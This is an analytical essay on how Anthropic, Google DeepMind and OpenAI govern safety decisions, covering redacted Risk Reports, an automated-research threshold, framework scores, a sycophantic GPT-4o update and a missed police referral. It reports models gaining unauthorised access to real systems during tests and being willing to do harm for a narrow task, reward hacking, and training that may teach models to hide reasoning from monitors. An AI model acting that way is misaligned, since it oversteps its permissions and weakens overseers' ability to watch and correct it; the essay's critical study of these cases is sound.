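Anthropic can withhold parts of a Risk Report from the public to comply with the law or a contract, to protect trade secrets or someone's privacy, or to keep dangerous information from people who might use it. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. The report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

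Several groups can read more than the public can.

| Readers | What they receive |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final report with nothing redacted |
| All other staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted version |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, the decisions based on it and the internal comments |
| Reviewers in a formal external review | The report, or the sections they are reviewing, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them |
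| The public | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |

Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full text. Anthropic changed the rule because it was growing, and because it thought some information was important to the assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. Even 200 people is far more than would fit on a review board, and should be enough to include several specialists in each subject. But the policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses them, and a list made up mainly of people who worked on the models would provide fewer fresh opinions than you would expect from its size.

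Readers of the full report also act as a check on the redactions. An external review is compulsory if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions remove so much that readers of the public version could not judge Anthropic's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions go this far, and employees who have read the full version are well placed to argue that they do.

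In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company. Apart from confidential details, the reviewer can publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's redactions or its behaviour during the review. The review comes after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, so it is more likely to affect the next decision than the one under review. Anthropic hopes to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust receive reports, but does not yet require this.

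### The dispute over automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of how a finding moves through this process. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is the probable cause.

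This second test requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling the speed would fit two normal years of progress into one, so training would have to become about 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year. This is much more demanding than doubling how much each researcher gets done.

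In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of the threshold. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. METR examined the automated research section of that month's Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR used, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal review suggests that someone inside Anthropic had examined the experts' argument, though outsiders cannot judge how hard the reviewers challenged it.

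The experts' next report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. They kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Their best tests had become too easy to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic concluded that its models had not yet reached the threshold. Under the policy, Amodei and the officer had to approve this conclusion, but neither had to publish separate reasons for agreeing.

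Anthropic then let METR test the conclusion against internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks doing so, with access to interviews with researchers and to test scores, including those of three unreleased models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

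METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give the company time to prepare, so a model could cross it some time before becoming very dangerous.

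Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than it would like. McCandlish, the former Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other companies a guide to going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second argument is a reasonable concern about an information hazard, but Anthropic would want to keep the same facts from competitors anyway, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive mattered more.

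On 2 November, Anthropic's filings for a stock market listing warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. An amendment on 10 November, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, announced that the company had determined that it had met it. Anthropic based this on the progress it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have seen enough in current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. The policy allows both conclusions because it applies to a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

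METR's work may have contributed to the change, but the filing of 2 November shows that Anthropic was already close to this view before the review came out. It is still encouraging that Anthropic gave a critic enough access to disagree with it in public, and then moved towards the critic's position within a week.

Anthropic revised the definition of the threshold on 8 July, a week before the end of the period that the August report covered. The new wording excludes a case in which progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it is much faster than it would have been without AI, so the threshold is now harder to cross. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway improvement and had found this difficult to define, which may be true. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose such changes and then approve the assessments that apply them. The board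 must also approve the changes, but a director would have to understand a rather technical definition to prevent the two of them from moving the threshold.

### Faults that the reviewers found late

Anthropic's August report also disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026, some conversations with contractors were not covered by the company's classifiers. These are automated filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that this was the most serious item in the report. Most coverage had focused on Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

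The February Risk Report came out during those eleven months. Experts, internal reviewers, the chief executive and the officer were all involved in producing it, and none of them noticed the gap. Reviewing an argument is a different skill from checking that a filter is switched on, and an officer who works mainly from written reports will tend to miss the faults that their writers missed. The disclosure does count in favour of the reports, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he was initially sceptical of them but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it could have withheld. He was assuming that it had not left out anything worse.

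Problems in training are even harder for a company's leaders to see. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. Each set of tasks, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. A badly designed environment can teach a model to earn rewards by cheating or causing harm, which is known as "reward hacking" (Fortune, 2026). This behaviour can then affect what the model does in other situations.

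Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, has sections on evaluating environments and monitoring training data. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, but can act on a faulty environment only after engineers have noticed it.

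Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, criticised this part of Anthropic's process in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In 8 per cent of training environments, a model's chain of thought was exposed to the system that decided its rewards. A model that loses rewards for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less useful. The critic at Redwood suspected that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for checking them all, and thought that examining 100 random samples would probably have exposed the problem, but acknowledged that this was speculation. If it is right, Anthropic had an officer responsible for the whole policy but nobody responsible for a fairly simple check.

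Anthropic acted more forcefully after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four such incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), posted on 31 August, attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's testers had found both faults and described them in earlier system cards, before they caused trouble outside the company.

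The company also paused some training environments. It told Axios it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the closed computer systems where models train. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier position that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

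### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 let the company use interim measures if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards that were not ready, but these measures had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, whatever other developers were doing.

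Version 3.0 dropped this unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic would then delay until it had matched their precautions.

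Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined the company because of the pledge, for instance. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin later included the change in a list of Anthropic decisions he thought were at odds with its reputation for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, recounts the exchange that followed, in which Amodei replied with his own list, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biological information and supporting a California safety law. Mowshowitz agreed that the company had given up a lot to do these things.

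Anthropic mainly argues that the world's risk depends on all the leading developers. If one company pauses and the others continue, it says, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it.

The first part of this argument is plausible, although every developer could justify continuing by pointing to the others. The reminder that Anthropic may still pause does not really address the critics' concern. They wanted a promise that would hold when pausing was expensive, and the option to pause does not commit the company to doing so.

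The Responsible Scaling Officer still has the formal power to approve decisions, but withholding approval has become harder to justify. Under the old rules, the officer could point out that required safeguards were missing, and a chief executive who wanted to continue would have had to break the policy or change it publicly. Now the officer may have to show that the risks outweigh the benefits, including any benefit from keeping up with competitors. Reasonable people can disagree about that, and a chief executive who disagrees will not appear to be breaking a promise.

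The new rules do let the officer use discretion to object to dangers that no threshold covers. Because the officer's duties include interpreting the policy, the officer can also insist that a case for continuing go to the board and the Trust for approval if it depends heavily on what rivals are doing. That might be the officer's most useful power in a serious dispute.

The November decision on automated research could have been the first real test of the two remaining promises to delay. But the first promise applies only with clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei believes the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about other companies' private safety work. Neither condition seems likely to be met soon.

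On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay calling for laws to slow the automation of AI research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It must now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on that model's successors, except for safety work.

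Amodei maintained that no safety incident had triggered the training delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay is better evidence for Anthropic's position than the assurance it gave in April, because the company gave up time it valued. The delay also came soon after a stock market listing, so future delays may annoy shareholders as well as product teams. Trading was due to start on 19 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Amodei has promised to extend the current delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. An officer who wanted more time could hold him to that promise more easily than to either of those in the policy.

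## Google DeepMind's councils and what outsiders can verify

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, spreads safety review across several bodies, whereas OpenAI relies on one advisory group and Anthropic on one officer. Google has published short descriptions of most of these bodies, but its safety framework does not name the body that approves a model with dangerous abilities.

### The councils and their leaders

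The Responsibility and Safety Council has the broadest remit. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it intends to develop AI. It also advises teams on their most important work. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page listed the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. Google DeepMind (2025) said in a December post that the council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments.

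The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In an April post, Google DeepMind (2025) described the council's job as analysing these risks and recommending safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council.

Both councils seem mainly to evaluate and advise. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a separate Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google reviews the applications it builds on those models separately. It also has an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. This council makes recommendations to the board and management, so some directors may hear about safety problems early. But its topics include scientific "moonshots" and international standards,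 which are much broader than deciding how to respond to one model's biology tests.

In the invented case from the first section, the virologist's report could interest the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and the Launch Review forum. That would give it more readers, but each body might assume another was dealing with it.

The leadership may have changed since March. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a reorganisation of Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, who had run it, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it day to day and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

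Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September. This would put the team closer to the company's lobbying. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the team as the specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

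DIGITIMES reports that some people inside Google worried the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. The move has some merit, since the testers no longer answer to the people who build Gemini. But lobbyists want to tell governments that the company's models are safe, and a bad test result makes that harder. If King moved with the team, a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council now also works in the part of Google responsible for public policy.

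### How a safety case gets approved

The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. The company's *Frontier safety* page still listed this version as the newest in July. Google DeepMind's main capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. For example, a model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm "at severe scale". Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

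Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model at one of these needs an assessment of its residual risk. A model at a critical level needs a safety case as well, and it goes through these steps:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each level. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.
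2. If the model reaches an "alert threshold", set slightly below the critical level, staff analyse the danger and draw up a response plan. They bring in outside experts as needed.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, staff develop safeguards, test them, estimate the residual risk and write the safety case.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind can release the model only after it has agreed.
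5. After release, staff send any important changes to the safety case back for review.

Alert thresholds can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores, so the virologist's conversation with the model could trigger an alert. However, the response plan may consist only of raising the alert threshold, if staff think the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold makes sense when a test has become too easy to be informative. It is also the most convenient option four weeks before a release, and the framework does not require anyone outside the assessment team to approve it.

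A release to a few trusted testers can go ahead without the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. When judging misuse risk, reviewers can also consider whether another company's model is equally capable and less well protected, because the new release might then add little danger. In such cases, Google DeepMind's framework requires neither the public announcement that OpenAI's requires nor the board approval that Anthropic's sometimes requires.

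Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the type of risk. A model that has reached a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation needs approval for outside release, but not for internal use. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing the model. But the break-ins during Anthropic's safety tests did not depend on any employee intending harm.

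The rules for misaligned models and automated research require approval for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant level. An ordinary safety test might not count as high-risk.

### The unnamed decision-maker

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that version 3.0 removed these names in September 2025. Version 3.1 uses the phrase "appropriate governance function" five times without defining it.

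Google DeepMind lists a description of its governance structure among the additions in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The one-paragraph description calls the structure "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but it does not name any body or describe any procedure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls this section "thin".

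The Launch Review forum seems the most likely body to perform the governance function, because it approves model releases. But the function also includes approving some internal uses and reviewing safety cases after release, which are not launches in the usual sense, so different bodies may handle different parts.

An outsider therefore cannot tell how many people approve a safety case, whether any of them is a biologist, or whether they include the people who built the model. The framework does not specify a quorum or a voting rule, so one objector might be able to stop a release or might be outvoted. It also specifies no deadline for a decision and no procedure for telling senior executives or the board about a disagreement. Outsiders cannot tell who at Google DeepMind would have the role that the chief executive or the board has in the invented case.

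A company as large as Google has some reason to write its rules this way. It can send different models to different reviewers and reorganise without rewriting the framework, which it might otherwise have had to do in August. The old wording was less informative than it looks, because "and/or" left open which council had to agree, but employees and regulators could at least tell from it whom to ask. Google could keep the flexibility and clear up most of the uncertainty by listing the current bodies on a web page and updating it after each reorganisation.

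Developers can also disclose who sits on their review groups. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, states in its framework that its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

Outsiders can check more of the technical evidence. Google published a report on how it tested Gemini 3 against the critical capability levels and why it thought the model was safe to release. It also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. Experts can use these documents to challenge the company's conclusion, but can't learn from them whether anyone inside the company had already raised the same objections and been overruled.

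### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had made the same promise but had not kept it. The researchers used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas.

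A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. Its framework scored 0 if it did not mention the practice, 10 if it barely acknowledged the practice, 50 if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 only if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

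The governance criteria cover how a company makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, staff attitudes to risk, and openness with outsiders.

| Company | Governance | Overall | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
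| Microsoft | 25% | 18% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

All the overall scores are low, partly because the researchers deliberately set an ideal that no AI company meets. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median was 20 per cent. Companies could therefore improve their governance scores a good deal by adopting existing practices. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, so there is reason for some caution about G42's second place on governance.

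Google DeepMind scored close to the median overall, but only Magic and Cohere scored lower on governance.

| Criterion | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding on development and release | At least 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Escalation procedures | 10% or less | No figure in the main text | 50% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Advisory committee | No figure in the main text | 90% | 10% |
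| Ability to challenge management | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| Board risk committee | 10% or less | 90% | 25% |
| Internal audit | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Public description of governance | 10% | 75% | 50% |

Google DeepMind's best score in this table is for its published rules on when a model can go ahead. It scored badly on criteria that require a company to name people or bodies. The researchers also lowered its score for advice and challenge when version 3.0 dropped the councils' names.

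Anthropic scored 75 per cent on the risk officer criterion because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI scored 90 per cent on the advisory committee criterion because of its Safety Advisory Group. Each company scored poorly on the criterion where the other did well. This scoring seems a little harsh, because a company could reasonably choose either an officer or a committee.

The escalation scores mostly concern what a company would do in an emergency, such as pausing training or restricting access to a model. NVIDIA got the highest mark, 75 per cent, partly for promising regular safety drills. A separate criterion covers how test results reach senior managers and the board, and OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75 per cent on it. Anthropic's 50 per cent for escalation therefore doesn't measure how the virologist's report would be passed on within the company.

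### Published promises and actual practice

The study's main limitation is that it grades published frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Google DeepMind probably does more. It has councils and a Launch Review forum, but they could not count towards its grade because version 3.0 of its framework did not mention them. xAI did less in at least one case, when it released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

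The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. The study put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The SaferAI researchers defend their narrower approach by arguing that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a model card or research paper may describe something a company did once. This is reasonable, but it makes Google DeepMind's governance score of 12 per cent better evidence about its openness than about the quality of its reviews.

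Under the study's criteria, a company can score highly for describing a process even if the process is badly designed. The Safety Advisory Group earned 90 per cent even though OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The study partly accounts for this in a separate score, giving OpenAI only 50 per cent for the ability to challenge management.

Some of the scores are based on documents that have since been replaced. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and say their scores do not reflect the February 2026 rewrite. The rewrite keeps the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the score for that role would probably stay the same. Anthropic's 50 per cent for being willing to halt development should fall, because the company has dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Its 75 per cent for external audit might rise, because reviews that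 used to check only whether it had followed its procedures now examine its Risk Reports.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework changes less on governance than on misalignment. It still has no risk officer or named committee, and a passing reference to "escalation procedures" would earn about 10 per cent on the study's scale. Version 3.0 had no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk, and Google DeepMind has now added some.

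OpenAI's scores are the closest to current, because the company had not replaced its April 2025 framework by mid-November 2026. If the promised new version makes review by the Safety Advisory Group optional, the 90 per cent score for its advisory committee would be hard to justify.

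## Two OpenAI decisions in which staff warnings did not prevail

A company's published framework can show how it intends to treat staff warnings, but outsiders rarely learn what happened to a particular one. Two OpenAI decisions from 2025 are exceptions. In April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, although some testers thought the updated model behaved oddly. In June, it banned a user who had described gun violence but did not report her to the police, although some staff reportedly wanted it to. She killed eight people the following February. OpenAI's accounts of these decisions do not mention its Safety Advisory Group, which deals with harm on a much larger scale.

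### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

Most of what is known about the first case comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged this could be a safety problem, especially for users' mental health.

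The company had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Staff checked the model in four ways before its release.

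| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
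| Trial with a small number of users (an "A/B test") | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly report it in this update. Some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

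OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". It has not said who made the decision, or whether that person spoke to the testers or read a summary. "Slightly off" may be a tester's exact words or a stronger complaint that was softened as colleagues passed it on.

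The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to give automated tests and user trials more weight than the experts' "vibe checks", OpenAI's informal name for hands-on testing. The mistake is easy to make, because the decision-maker had two sets of favourable numbers and one vague complaint, and giving all three equal weight would favour the update.

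A better approach is to ask how much each check's result would differ if the model were faulty. To take invented figures, suppose that one update in ten makes a model seriously sycophantic. A user trial goes well for 80 per cent of sound updates and, because people enjoy flattery, for 90 per cent of sycophantic ones. Experts feel uneasy about 10 per cent of sound updates and 50 per cent of sycophantic ones. The trial is of little use here, because a good result slightly raises the probability that the update is sycophantic, from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the experts are also uneasy, and their reactions are independent of the trial, the probability rises to about 38 per cent.

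The real trial had a further weakness, since OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to help judge it. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably earn it in a trial too. OpenAI admitted in an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises a bad idea and regret it later.

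The automated tests were misleading for a different reason. If nobody has written a test for a fault, the results look the same whether or not the fault exists. The hands-on testers were best placed to notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure. But in a process that gives most weight to numbers, they have to prove the problem with a measurement they don't have. The virologist in the invented case would face the same difficulty.

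There are some good arguments for OpenAI's decision, though. Experts probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. The update was also easy to withdraw, so releasing it was a more reasonable risk than releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon. However, OpenAI could not undo any bad decisions that users made on the model's advice. Taking a few days to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm. The testers could have picked out the replies they liked least, and colleagues could have checked how often the model produced similar ones.

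OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability, hallucination (making things up) and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user metrics looked good. It planned an opt-in early testing phase for users, and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

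The new rule is an improvement because a tester's impression can now be a formal reason to stop a release. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be, or who decides, so an executive who wants to launch can still conclude that a tester's concern is too slight to matter. Requiring a written answer to every tester's objection before release would help. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that bad behaviour can delay a model there, although it is easier to argue against releasing a model that exceeds its authorised scope than one with an odd tone.

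### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In the second case, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account for "furtherance of violent activities", in the words of a company statement quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

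About a dozen employees discussed the case. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper also drawing on the *Journal*, reported that some of them thought her posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not contact the police. It had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

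Reports differ on who made this decision. The Decoder and The Standard attribute it to the company's management, but Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), citing the same *Journal* report, attributes it to the dozen employees. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for negligence and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, claims that the company ignored its human reviewers' advice to notify the RCMP. The province's claim implies that executives overruled the people who had examined the chats, while Fortune's version implies that the reviewers disagreed among themselves and the more cautious side lost, which would require a different remedy.

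On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

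Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that they left disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, and that the justice minister threatened new legislation. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She said that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", but that it had since changed its criteria and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised to the town.

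According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI previously said that it might contact the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat to other people. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI now says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must still be imminent, but reviewers can now judge it to be so even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI does not list these criteria or identify who makes the final decision.

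### Privacy and the case for warning others

OpenAI has good reasons not to report everyone who writes about violence. People ask ChatGPT about violence because they are writing fiction, studying history or following the news, or because they are frightened or angry. The Standard reports that OpenAI limited its alerts to imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. A mistaken referral could bring armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel. People who expect the police to see their chats may also stop discussing violent thoughts, including some whom a helpline could have calmed.

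The number of users makes this worse. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot, roughly as many as used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and that 50 of them are planning an attack. An automated filter that catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 other users would still flag about 50,000 harmless people. That is more than 1,100 for each attacker it caught, and no police force would want such a list.

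But this is an argument against reporting every flagged account, and Van Rootselaar's case had gone further than a flag. Human reviewers had read her chats, and a dozen employees had found them worrying enough to debate. Users who reach that stage are presumably much more likely to be dangerous than those a filter picks out. OpenAI had also already intruded on her privacy by reading the chats, so the remaining question was whether to tell the police as well.

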